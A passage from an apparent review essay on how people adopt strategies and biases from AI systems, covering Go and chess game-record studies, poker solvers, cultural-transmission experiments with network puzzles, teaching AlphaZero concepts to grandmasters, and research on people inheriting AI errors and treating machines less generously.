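| HHI | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Effective number of moves (*q* = 1) | 2.45 | 2.97 | 2.45 |
| Effective number of moves (*q* = 2) | 2.17 | 2.94 | 2.17 |
| Divergence from the old shares, in bits | 0 | 0.106 | 0.286 |

In the full swap, the most common move and the rarest move exchange frequencies. Most players are now doing something different, but the HHI and the Hill numbers do not change. Measures of variety can therefore fail to show a complete change in which moves are popular.

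### Corner sequences

Choi and colleagues counted how often each sequence of the first eight alternating moves appeared in the corner where fighting begins, using professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years, the four most popular sequences made up 8% to 13% of play. Soon after AI-powered programs became public, the top four's share reached 37%. Four of the five sequences that became most popular had been rare before, including one that rose from almost nothing to 18.7%.

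The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. The effective number of corner sequences, which is the inverse of the HHI, therefore fell from about 200 to about 20. Players also started spending less time on these opening sequences and more on the later, less predictable parts of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the openings at home.

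The strongest players changed most. Choi and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of the professional rankings. Ten sequences accounted for 66.8% of the top group's play in 2021, up from about 4% in 2003. In the bottom group, their share rose from about 2.5% to 52.6%. The researchers suggest that it takes great skill to see why a program's move works and how to follow it up. The best players also have no stronger human to learn from, so they have more to gain from a program.

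Even the bottom group plays Go for a living. These players know how to study a stronger player's moves, and a better opening wins them games and money. An office worker usually has weaker reasons to copy a chatbot, so the speed of change in Go is probably close to the upper limit for other fields.

### Four centuries of opening moves

Beheim covered a much longer period, with 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, but counted only the first two stones of each game. The rules allow 16,902 ways to place them, counting mirror images and rotations as the same. Players in the archive used 256 of these, and eight accounted for 90% of games.

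Variety peaked in the early twentieth century, when young professionals, including Go Seigen, tried radical new openings. Most of their experiments disappeared after the Second World War. Variety recovered in the 1970s and 1980s, then fell to low points in 1996 and 2012. The decline in this part of the game came before strong AI, and variety rose somewhat when AI arrived. Beheim notes that the earlier decline happened as players moved from competing in many small communities to competing in a few very large ones, which may have let them settle on the same openings more quickly.

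Year-to-year divergence jumped in 2018 and soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Beheim found the same pattern in moves three to five. He concludes that AI caused a modest, short-lived disruption, much smaller than the changes of the early and mid-twentieth century.

"Short-lived" here describes the rate of change. Each year's play is compared with the previous year's, so the divergence falls when players stop changing, whether or not they return to their old moves. A quick and permanent switch would therefore also produce a brief spike. If the shares in the example above moved to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and stayed there for ten years, the yearly divergence would be 0.106 bits once and zero after that. Comparing each year with the original shares would give 0.106 bits every time.

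Beheim has other reasons for thinking the effect is modest. The main families of openings are the same as before AlphaGo. He also mapped games by how many additions, deletions and substitutions it would take to turn one game's first 50 moves into another's, and found no new clusters after AI arrived. But the main directions on this map correspond to the first two moves, so players could change many corner sequences without forming a new cluster. The early corner invasion that AlphaGo made famous comes after the first two stones, so a count of those stones cannot detect it. Beheim accepts that programs have altered many well-known sequences.

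Players also had less to change in their opening moves, because programs that learned without human examples opened much as human professionals did. Beheim takes this as a sign that centuries of human trial and error had already found good openings, though he adds that AlphaGo's play would have seemed far stranger to players in 1916 than it did in 2016.

### Tension across the board

A strong Go player can settle a local fight at once or leave it unresolved and play elsewhere. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much of the board players leave unsettled. They divided each position into groups of stones and contested empty areas, and used KataGo to predict who would end up controlling each point. They then repeatedly added a stone at random to see which predictions changed together. They strongly linked groups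 and areas whose predictions changed together, especially those close to each other.

The "tension" of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It grows when many parts of the board depend strongly on one another. Two groups joined by a link of strength *w* have a tension of *w*, and three groups with a link of that strength between every pair have a tension of 2*w*.

Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 professional games for each four-year period since 1980. The total was fairly steady until about 2008, rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level. Professionals' play after 2016 came close to that of Leela Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Tension falls as amateurs get stronger, because beginners create a lot of it by accident in crowded local fights, so better play alone would not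 obviously raise it.

The early start makes it hard to attribute the whole change to AI. Cerioli and colleagues point out that 2008 was soon after the first successful programs based on random simulated games, such as Crazy Stone. But in 2008 Crazy Stone could beat a professional only with a large head start, so professionals had little reason to imitate it. Online play is another possible cause, since Beheim found that openings began to change faster after the internet arrived. The sample also mixes international cups with Japanese title matches, and a change in the mix could raise or lower the average. The fitted straight line shows a rise over 47 years but is not a test for a jump in 2016.

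### How the Go studies fit together

| Study | What the researchers counted | Years | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | quality of the first 60 moves; first new move on the whole board | 1950–2021 | better moves and earlier novelty after 2016 |
| Choi and colleagues | eight-move sequences in one corner | 2003–2021 | effective number of sequences down from about 200 to 20 |
| Beheim | first two stones | 1600–2024 | rapid change in 2018, slightly more variety |
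| Cerioli and colleagues | links between parts of the board over 200 moves | 1980–2026 | more tension from about 2008, with a peak in 2016–2019 |

Go games can become more novel and less varied at the same time because a game may be new as a whole even if each part is familiar. If professionals used only 20 sequences in each corner, the four corners would still allow 160,000 combinations, without counting the order in which the players start them. A game is also new when a popular corner sequence appears with an unfamiliar arrangement of stones elsewhere on the board.

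The choice of baseline also matters, because a change can be the largest in a player's career and still be small in the history of the game. Choi and colleagues describe the use of standard patterns as remarkably stable before AI, and their figures from 2003 onwards support this. Beheim looks back far enough to include the upheavals of the 1930s and the postwar years, and the AI period looks calm by comparison.

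The corner sequences are the strongest evidence that people adopt tactics from AI. The change was large and abrupt, followed years of stability, and involved specific moves that people had rarely made. The evidence on first moves shows that professionals kept most of their opening repertoire and changed what came after it.

### AlphaGo's debut or programs at home?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but professionals could not use it to analyse their own games. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* compares the months after that match with the period after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available. It uses 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and measures how much win probability each move lost compared with Leela Zero's choice. The losses barely changed in the first period and fell clearly in the second. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 50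 moves of a game.

Some players had started copying AlphaGo before then. Baker and Fan describe its new variation in the "Magic Sword", a complex family of corner sequences. In this variation, AlphaGo gave up access to the outside in exchange for territory. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, played the line in a tournament and won. Players had adopted both this line and the early corner invasion by the spring of 2017. They could therefore copy single tactics from published games within about a year, but their play in general improved only later.

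The two papers use different dates for the first program that players could run themselves. Choi and colleagues start from the release of Leela in February 2017, and the other paper starts from the release of Leela Zero eight months later. The quality of play hardly improved between the two releases, so Leela alone seems to have had little effect on it. The figures for corner sequences are yearly, so they cannot show whether players changed their openings before they began to play better.

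Shin and his co-authors attribute the improvement to players seeing a program's "reasoning process". Tools built on Leela Zero showed several candidate moves, the likely continuation after each, and the estimated chance of winning. A player could also try a different move and see how it changed that chance. Choi and colleagues, writing about the same kind of program, say that AI does not explain its moves. Both descriptions are fair, because a player can find out that an idea fails and which reply defeats it, but has to work out the general lesson alone. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that players improved because they could now check any position as often as they liked.

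Most studies of game records compare play before and after AI, with no group of players who went without it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* is a partial exception because it compares professionals in South Korean military service with other professionals. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and professionals who were serving when the AI programs appeared could play at most one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the computers to study with AI. Their play did not improve, and after October 2017 the average loss per move fell by 0.28 percentage points more among other professionals than among those in the military.

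Between AlphaGo's debut and October 2017, the estimated difference was only 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.13, so the data are also compatible with an effect of 0.28 points in those months. The comparison with soldiers supports the claim that access to AI helped, but it is much weaker evidence that watching AlphaGo did not help.

Military service might itself have held players back. The researchers checked this with players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant decline relative to the others. After 2017, however, soldiers missed both the AI programs and study sessions with colleagues who had used them. The difference between the groups therefore includes whatever professionals learned from AI through their colleagues, and there is no way to tell how much of the difference that explains.

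In game records, delegation to a program can also look like learning. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online tournament match, and later confessed. Her first 50 moves in that game lost an average of 1.02 percentage points each, compared with 2.35 in her other games. Undetected cases like this would make people look more skilful than they are. But they cannot explain the main improvement, because it was already visible in data that end in March 2020, before the pandemic moved many matches online.

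### Chess

Chess players got used to strong programs over a longer period. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and ordinary computers later became strong enough for any serious player to train with. Beheim cites Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), who report that playing strength rose noticeably after Deep Blue, especially among younger players in the early 2000s. Players have continued to improve since then, with no clear break in the trend after later programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero.

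The records of moves also suggest gradual change. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) analysed 3.45 million games by strong players from 1971 to 2019. The share of games that began with each of White's first moves stayed about the same throughout. After the first 16 to 20 moves, counting both sides, positions rarely repeat, so researchers cannot track how popular a particular choice is. Most of the visible change comes between these two stages, in positions that players reach often but have not fully worked out.

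One such position is the Najdorf Sicilian, a well-known chess opening reached after five moves by each side. Some of White's replies stayed popular for decades. Advancing the pawn in front of the king's bishop fell out of use, while advancing the pawn in front of the king's rook one square, once rare, quickly became popular.

Lappo and colleagues studied why chess moves gain or lose popularity by testing for departures from a model in which each year's players in effect copy moves at random from the previous year's games. Some moves gained popularity in a way that fitted copying successful or prestigious players. Others had an advantage because they were rare, the opposite of conformity, which makes sense in chess because an opponent has probably not prepared for an unusual move. The researchers suggest that chess programs and online broadcasts may have contributed to these patterns, but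 their model does not separate their effects.

Lappo and colleagues also describe a recent style that imitates computers, with long memorised openings and risky pawn advances. The best-known example is advancing a rook's pawn up the edge of the board towards the enemy king. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, often played this way, and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that it had influenced him. Bent Larsen, a leading grandmaster of the 1960s and 1970s, was already known for this advance, so if AI made it more common, it did so by changing players' opinion of an old idea. Carlsen's remark is good evidence of AlphaZero's influence on him, but showing how many others followed would require a count of such advances over time.

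AlphaZero also rediscovered much of what people already knew. Beheim cites McGrath and colleagues (2021), who found that it came to play many of the same opening moves as human players, in roughly the same proportions. This may be one reason White's first moves have changed so little.

Chess once had something closer to a social norm. In the eighteenth century, players could regard it as ungentlemanly to decline a gambit, an offer of material in return for an attack. By the world championship of 1927, almost every game began with the Queen's Gambit Declined. Lappo and colleagues mention this change as part of a long shift from winning with style to patient positional play. Players had stopped treating acceptance as a matter of honour long before computers could play chess. A modern professional who adopts a computer's opening rarely has to worry about seeming improper.

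### Poker

Poker differs from Go and chess because players cannot see each other's cards and must sometimes bluff. Programs called solvers calculate strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Before the house's fee, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, if both players take each position equally often.

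A simple case shows what a solver recommends. There is $100 in the pot, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another $100. The opponent can fold or call, which means matching the bet. A call wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 against the unbeatable hand. At equilibrium, one-third of the bets are bluffs, so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. A bluff wins $100 if the opponent folds and loses $100 if the opponent calls. The opponent calls half the time, so bluffing breaks even.

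The right share of bluffs rises with the size of the bet, from one-quarter for a $50 bet into a $100 pot to two-fifths for a $200 bet. Before strong programs appeared, most players seldom bet more than the pot. Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon program that beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017, often did. Pluribus, its successor for six-player games, often opened the betting in a new round after only calling in the previous one, which many players had regarded as a beginner's mistake.

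Experts who study with solvers still deliberately depart from the solvers' strategies, because an equilibrium strategy protects a player against strong opponents but does not take full advantage of weak ones. If opponents in the example call only 40% of the time, each bluff earns an average of $20, so a player should bluff with every worthless hand. If they call 60% of the time, each bluff loses an average of $20, so the player should never bluff.

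Another reason is that solver strategies are complex. A player can start with any of 1,326 two-card combinations, and a solver may recommend betting with some of them 30% of the time and checking otherwise. Players simplify this into rules they can remember, such as using one bet size where the solver uses three. A solver's recommendations also depend on what the user enters, including the opponent's likely hands and the possible bet sizes. In tournaments, chips do not convert directly into prize money, so a strategy that wins the most chips may not win the most money.

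Most of the evidence that solvers changed how people play poker is testimony from professionals and coaches. They say that they study with solvers, that very large bets have become more common, and that players who refuse to study fall behind. They know the game well, but many also sell lessons or software, and none sees a representative sample of play. Records of hands could test the claim about bet sizes. They would be less useful for studying bluffing, because a player whose opponent folds does not have to show their cards.

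Poker players also have more trouble than Go players telling whether a borrowed tactic works, because luck can hide the difference between a good strategy and a bad one for thousands of hands. The tactic's value also depends on who else has adopted it, since frequent bluffing earns less as opponents learn to call. In both respects poker is more like bargaining than Go is. But a buyer who invents a rival offer to lower a price may well break a social norm, while a poker player who doubles the number of bluffs does not, because everyone at the table has agreed to be deceived.

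## Experiments in which people learn strategies from machines

Game records show that professionals changed how they play, but they seldom show who learned a move from whom. An experimenter can decide who watches a machine and who watches only other people, and can then take the machine away. In the most complete experiment of this kind, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, a team led by Levin Brinkmann and Thomas Eisenmann set up 30 small populations online and placed machine players in half of them, in the first generation only. They then tracked what people learned from one another.

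### A puzzle in which the best strategy looks bad

The researchers needed a strategy that a machine would find but people would miss. Each puzzle was a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. A player made ten moves from node to node, and each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. Players could see only the links leading out of nodes they had already reached.

The points had hidden levels, from 0 to 3. The lowest level offered links worth 200, but links worth 400 were open only from the highest, and every route from the lowest level to the highest included at least three losses of 50. A short-sighted player who always took the best link in sight could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A player who accepted three losses first could earn

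3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

Exact scores varied between networks, but even in the best case the better strategy has the lower score for most of the puzzle and takes the lead only on the seventh move.

| Points after | Short-sighted strategy | Three losses first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 600 | −150 |
| 6 moves | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 moves | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 moves | 2,000 | 2,650 |

The researchers compared participants' practice routes with random routes through the same networks and found that participants avoided losses. Participants took no losses on 1,785 routes, compared with 51 of the random routes, and three losses on 260, compared with 736. One participant wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all". Participants in the first generation became more reluctant to accept a loss over six practice puzzles, so extra time would probably not have led many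 of them to the better strategy.

The machines learned by trial and error, using a method that estimates how many points each move will eventually lead to. They could see no further ahead than people could, but they trained on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while people practised on six in the same time. They also began by moving at random, so they tried losing moves that people avoided. They settled on the short-sighted strategy at first and later found the better one.

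### Five generations of learners

The experiment had 1,155 participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. The first generation was all human in 15 populations and had five people and three machines in the other 15. All players in the later generations were people.

Each newcomer practised on two networks, saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation, and chose one of them as a demonstrator. Participants knew that some demonstrators might be machines, but not which. They watched the demonstrator solve a network, repeated the solution move by move, tried the same network alone and saw how their score compared. After four rounds, they solved four new networks, and the recordings became the lessons for the next generation. No network came up again in a later round, so participants had to learn a rule rather than memorise a route.

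In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, the better strategy survived to the last generation. In the other six, at least one person learned it from a machine, but it later died out. Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, only one found the strategy unaided, in the fourth generation, and described it as "I tried to keep losing". Four people in the next generation learned it from that participant. No one in the other 14 human-only populations found it.

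Overall, 86.7% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer available to them. In the second generation, 90% chose a machine. Nearly all of them had that option, since three of the eight players were machines and a random draw of five would exclude all three only once in 56 times. From the third generation onwards, the demonstrators were all people who had themselves learned from others, so anything participants knew of the machines' strategy had been passed on by other people. Records of professional Go do not show whether players learned a strategy this way or by studying directly with a program.

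In the populations that began with machines, between 30% and 50% of participants in each later generation could also state the strategy in words ("Take a loss for the first three moves", one wrote). Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, except in the one where a participant had discovered it. The researchers did not pass these descriptions on, so the strategy spread only by example.

The test for whether the strategy had survived was lenient, because a population passed if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, even if most of the others had not learned the strategy. In the second generation, people in the populations that began with machines averaged about 1,887 points, against 1,482 in the human-only populations. By the fifth, the averages were 1,815 and 1,586, which reduced the advantage from 405 points to 229. More than half of this narrowing came from improvement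 in the human-only populations, but about 72 points came from a decline in the populations that began with machines. After four rounds of human learning, the strategy was still common but slowly declining, and the experiment ended too soon to show whether the decline would have stopped.

### Hard to find, learnable and visibly better

The strategy in this puzzle met the three conditions that the researchers think a machine's discovery needs to last: people were unlikely to find it on their own, they could learn it, and they could see from their scores that it worked better.

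AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows what happens when people cannot learn what a machine has discovered. Its predictions are far better than any people could make unaided, but according to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, they have not yet given scientists new intuitions. Biologists use the program as a tool and would lose its skill if it disappeared.

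The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to find a puzzle that met all the conditions. In the first version, participants could see the whole network, but they did not discover the better strategy and could not repeat it when the researchers showed it to them. Written instructions helped only a little, as four of ten people could then carry out the strategy or describe it. When the researchers simplified the puzzle, most people learned the strategy, but some who had never seen it found it by working backwards from the large rewards. Hiding the unexplored links prevented this but again made the strategy harder to learn.

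Two more changes helped. The researchers removed the links from higher levels back to the lowest, which had tempted people to avoid further losses. They also threw out networks on which the short-sighted strategy scored higher. In the last pilot, nine of 20 people imitated the better strategy without error.

The researchers adjusted the puzzle until people could just about learn the strategy but almost never find it themselves, so the result of nine populations in 15 does not estimate how often machine discoveries survive among people. The experiment shows that such discoveries exist and can spread without the machine. The researchers had trouble building a suitable puzzle, which suggests that the right range of difficulty is narrow, at least when people have only minutes to learn.

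They explored this range further in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents, which could use either a short-sighted strategy or a better one worth twice as much. If an agent aims *k* attempts at the better strategy, and each succeeds with probability *d*, its chance of discovery is

*D* = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

Simulated people made ten attempts each and aimed 1% of them at the better strategy. Machines made up to 100,000 attempts and, in some versions, aimed half of them at the better strategy.

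Suppose that one in 1,000 attempts at the better strategy succeeds. A simulated person then has about one chance in 10,000 of discovering it, and 20 generations of 20 people together have a 4% chance. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts, half of them at the better strategy, has a 39% chance. Five such machines together have a 92% chance.

The strategy then disappeared if the simulated learners often failed to pick it up from their demonstrators. It also disappeared more easily if learners paid little attention to differences in performance, or if luck made scores a poor guide to skill. These factors mattered less when machines were present in every generation, because people who lost the strategy could relearn it from the machines. The number of machines in the first generation and the population size made little difference.

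### An algorithm's solutions that people dropped

Four years earlier, some of the same researchers had run a similar experiment in which the machine's influence quickly faded. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) describes how solutions were passed along chains of eight players. Each player chose a route through a network of six nodes. Two links led out of each node, and each link was worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points. Players could see the whole network. They watched a 15-second animation of the previous player's route and then had 15 seconds to enter eight moves of their own.

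The researchers made two chains of eight players for each of 800 networks, one with only people and one with an algorithm as the second player. The algorithm scored about as well as a person but had the opposite bias. People tend to stop considering a route once they see a large loss on it, while the algorithm was especially willing to look beyond one. It repeated the previous player's solution if its own was worse. The 177 participants played up to 80 rounds each and did not know whether the player before them was a person.

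On networks where fear of large losses lowered scores, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players at the same stage in human-only chains, which took about eight generations to improve by that much. The next person scored about 13 points more, a difference small enough to be chance. Later players had no advantage, although the researchers had predicted a lasting improvement.

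The solutions faded partly because people disliked the large losses in them. When solutions scored equally, participants copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's than from a person's. They did not know which solutions came from the algorithm, so prejudice against machines cannot explain the difference. They also copied less from human solutions that contained more large losses. The same bias that kept people from finding good routes also made them reluctant to keep good routes that someone else had found.

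On its project page *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes this as the first controlled experiment in which people learned from AI by observation, and says that researchers later looked for ways to make the learning last. The 2026 experiment changed several things at once.

| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What a learner saw | one previous player's solution | scores of five players, then the solutions of one |
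| What had to survive | a route through one network | a rule that worked on new networks |
| Skill of the machine | similar to a person's | far above a person's |
| Where machines played | second place in a chain of eight | three of the eight places in the first generation |
| Training | one animation, 15 seconds to respond | four rounds of watching, repeating and trying |
| What happened | the gain faded within two or three generations | nine of 15 populations kept the strategy |

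With so many differences, nobody can say which one was decisive, but a rough calculation shows how much the choice of demonstrator could matter. Suppose 45% of learners master a strategy when they see it, as in the last pilot. If each learner sees just one predecessor, the strategy survives four steps in only 0.45⁴, or about 4%, of chains. Now suppose that each learner picks the best of five people, and that a share *p* of the previous generation uses the strategy. The chance that at least one of the five uses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, so in the next generation

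share using the strategy = 0.45 × [1 − (1 − *p*)⁵]

In a large population this settles at about 42%. Most learners fail in both cases, but choice preserves the strategy because a few skilled people can each teach several others. The real populations did worse, and six of 15 lost the strategy. Groups of eight are vulnerable to bad luck, and people who only half understood the strategy may have become the next demonstrators.

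Brinkmann and colleagues suggested another remedy in 2022. In their simulations, the benefit could last if algorithms appeared throughout the chain instead of only once. Professional Go players have this kind of repeated exposure, since they can return to their programs every day.

### From network puzzles to bargaining

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a buyer who hears an AI agent announce its concessions. Participants in the 2026 study saw each demonstrator's average score before choosing one, and the scores were a good guide to skill. Buyers rarely have such a guide, and a single good price may be luck. The simulation suggests that under these conditions even an excellent tactic may die out unless the AI agent keeps demonstrating it.

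The experimenters also concealed which demonstrators were machines, and made humans and machines pause equally long between moves so that speed would not reveal the difference. At work, people usually know when a suggestion comes from a chatbot, which could make them more or less willing to follow it. An experiment that hides the source can measure the appeal of the strategy itself, but not how knowing the source would affect copying.

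A player who found a good route through a network also didn't make anyone else's route worth less. There was some competition, because bonuses depended on how participants ranked within their generation and condition, but nobody could respond to a rival's moves or object to them. In a negotiation, by contrast, when a buyer pays £200 less for a lathe, the seller receives £200 less and can refuse, retaliate or learn to counter the tactic. The participants also earned more if the people who learned from them did well, whereas a negotiator who discovers a profitable tactic may prefer to keep it from competitors.

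A typical participant finished in under 14 minutes, and each generation completely replaced the last. Newcomers had no habits in the task and no older colleagues who expected them to play in the usual way. In the conformity model described earlier, the payoff advantage was large and the pressure to conform was close to zero. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people can learn a useful skill from a machine and pass it on, but it offers almost no evidence about norms, because taking a 50-point loss did not break any.

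### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Much of what a strong chess program has learned cannot be stated in one sentence, unlike the better strategy in the network puzzle. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas inside AlphaZero that experts did not have, and then to teach those ideas by example.

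They looked for each idea, or "concept", as a direction in the program's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and an inferior one, and recorded the network's internal activity at each step *t* as lists of numbers, *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ. They then searched for a list of weights, *v*, that would

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step

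The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the preferred continuation as in the inferior one at every step. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant detail. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

This produced many concepts, so the researchers selected the teachable ones by using an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to make sure that any improvement came from the concept and not from extra training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

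The researchers then tested each concept for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between people. They rejected 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which left fewer than 2% of the original set.

The students were four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's intended continuations, but no labels or explanations, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

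| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack from a square where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's defences, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

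All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is limited. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the mix of gains and losses should make it at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The size of the benefit is therefore less certain than reported.

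The study also had no control group, such as players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, or who saw its solutions to unrelated puzzles instead. The new puzzles might have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters might also have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

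The study still adds to the network experiment, because the grandmasters seem to have learned from a handful of examples without rival demonstrators' scores to compare or a rule stated in words. They had decades of expertise, which most people who deal with AI systems lack. The researchers did not test whether the grandmasters used the ideas in tournaments or taught them to anyone else.

### Picking up a machine's mistakes

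People can also learn from a machine without choosing to, and what they learn may be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from images of cells. The cells were dark or light, and participants only had to decide which colour was more common. Some participants received advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right about most images but always wrong about those with one mix, such as 40% dark cells and 60% light.

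In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 images each, ten of which had the troublesome mix. Students who received advice got an average of 2.21 of those ten wrong, compared with 0.69 for students who didn't. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Results varied widely among the students with advice, so some probably followed most of the bad recommendations while others followed none. Those who rated the system as more accurate and helpful repeated more of its errors.

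The second experiment tested what happened once the advice stopped. In a new group of 199 people, about half classified 60 images with the AI system's advice and the rest classified them without it. Everyone then classified 25 more images alone. Those who had worked with the system kept making its mistakes. The images were no harder and the rule had not changed, so these participants had apparently absorbed the system's way of judging borderline cases.

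The bad habit gave nobody an advantage, so a machine can change what a person does even when its way of acting is worse, provided the person trusts it and stops checking. Such a habit should spread less easily than the strategy in the network puzzle, but only where people can compare results and so avoid copying it.

The same two researchers found the effect again in three more experiments with the same task, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the first, with 175 students, they told some that the system was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but students who read about the errors followed fewer bad recommendations and acquired less of the bias. A general warning about AI errors also helped in the second experiment, with 198 people. The third,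 with 243 people, included a group that worked without AI advice. The warning helped somewhat, but people who received advice still made more errors than those who received none.

The original team ran these replications, using an artificial disease and a simple colour judgement. Vicente and Matute also cite a case from real medical work. Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, and they believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. A single case cannot rule out other explanations, but it suggests that experts may also absorb a system's decision patterns.

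If people's judgements are slightly skewed, a system trained on them may learn the skew, exaggerate it and pass it back to its users. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot report experiments on this possibility with 1,401 participants. People who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased, and the increase was greater than when people interacted with one another. The effect appeared across several kinds of judgement and algorithm, including a widely used text-to-image program.

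Glickman and Sharot note that AI judgements tend to be less noisy than human ones. This could make a machine's bias easier to absorb, since people don't learn a consistent habit from a colleague whose errors change direction from day to day. The social judgements they studied are closer to norms than anything in the network puzzle. But a judgement about people is different from behaviour towards them, and a person can become more biased without believing that others share or approve of the bias.

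Relying on an assistant can become a habit. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people solved 11 fraction problems with a chatbot available beside the page, and 318 others solved the same problems without one. Everyone then got three more problems to do without the chatbot. The people who had used AI gave up more readily and did worse than those who had not.

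Thomas Eisenmann, a lead researcher on the 2026 network experiment, argues more hopefully in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries can help people develop new skills if people can understand them. The network and chatbot results are compatible because participants in the network experiment had to repeat each move themselves and then try the puzzle alone, while those with the chatbot could ask it for the answer.

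## Experiments on cooperation, fairness and social norms

Unlike the network puzzles, games about cooperation and fairness make one player's earnings depend on another's choices, so researchers can use them to test whether habits people form with machines carry over to how they treat each other. Many of these experiments, however, measure only how people treat the machines.

### The machine penalty

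*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 146 studies in which people dealt either with another person or with an artificial agent that performed equally well. People were about 0.65 standard deviations less generous and helpful towards the agents. For example, they shared less money in dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum. They also showed 0.38 standard deviations less moral concern, such as guilt. But they trusted the agents about as much as they trusted people, and their choices in games of strategy differed by no more than chance could explain.

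In a dictator game, the recipient cannot respond, so the dictator shares only out of generosity or a sense of obligation. In a strategic game, players can also gain by cooperating. The machine penalty may therefore come mostly from a weaker sense of obligation toward machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites an experiment by Karpus and colleagues (2021) that fits this reading. People expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, so distrust cannot explain why they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

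Being told that a partner is a bot can be enough to change how people respond. Yasseri and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a bot and misled others. The bots were better than people at getting a partner to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the partner knew they were bots.

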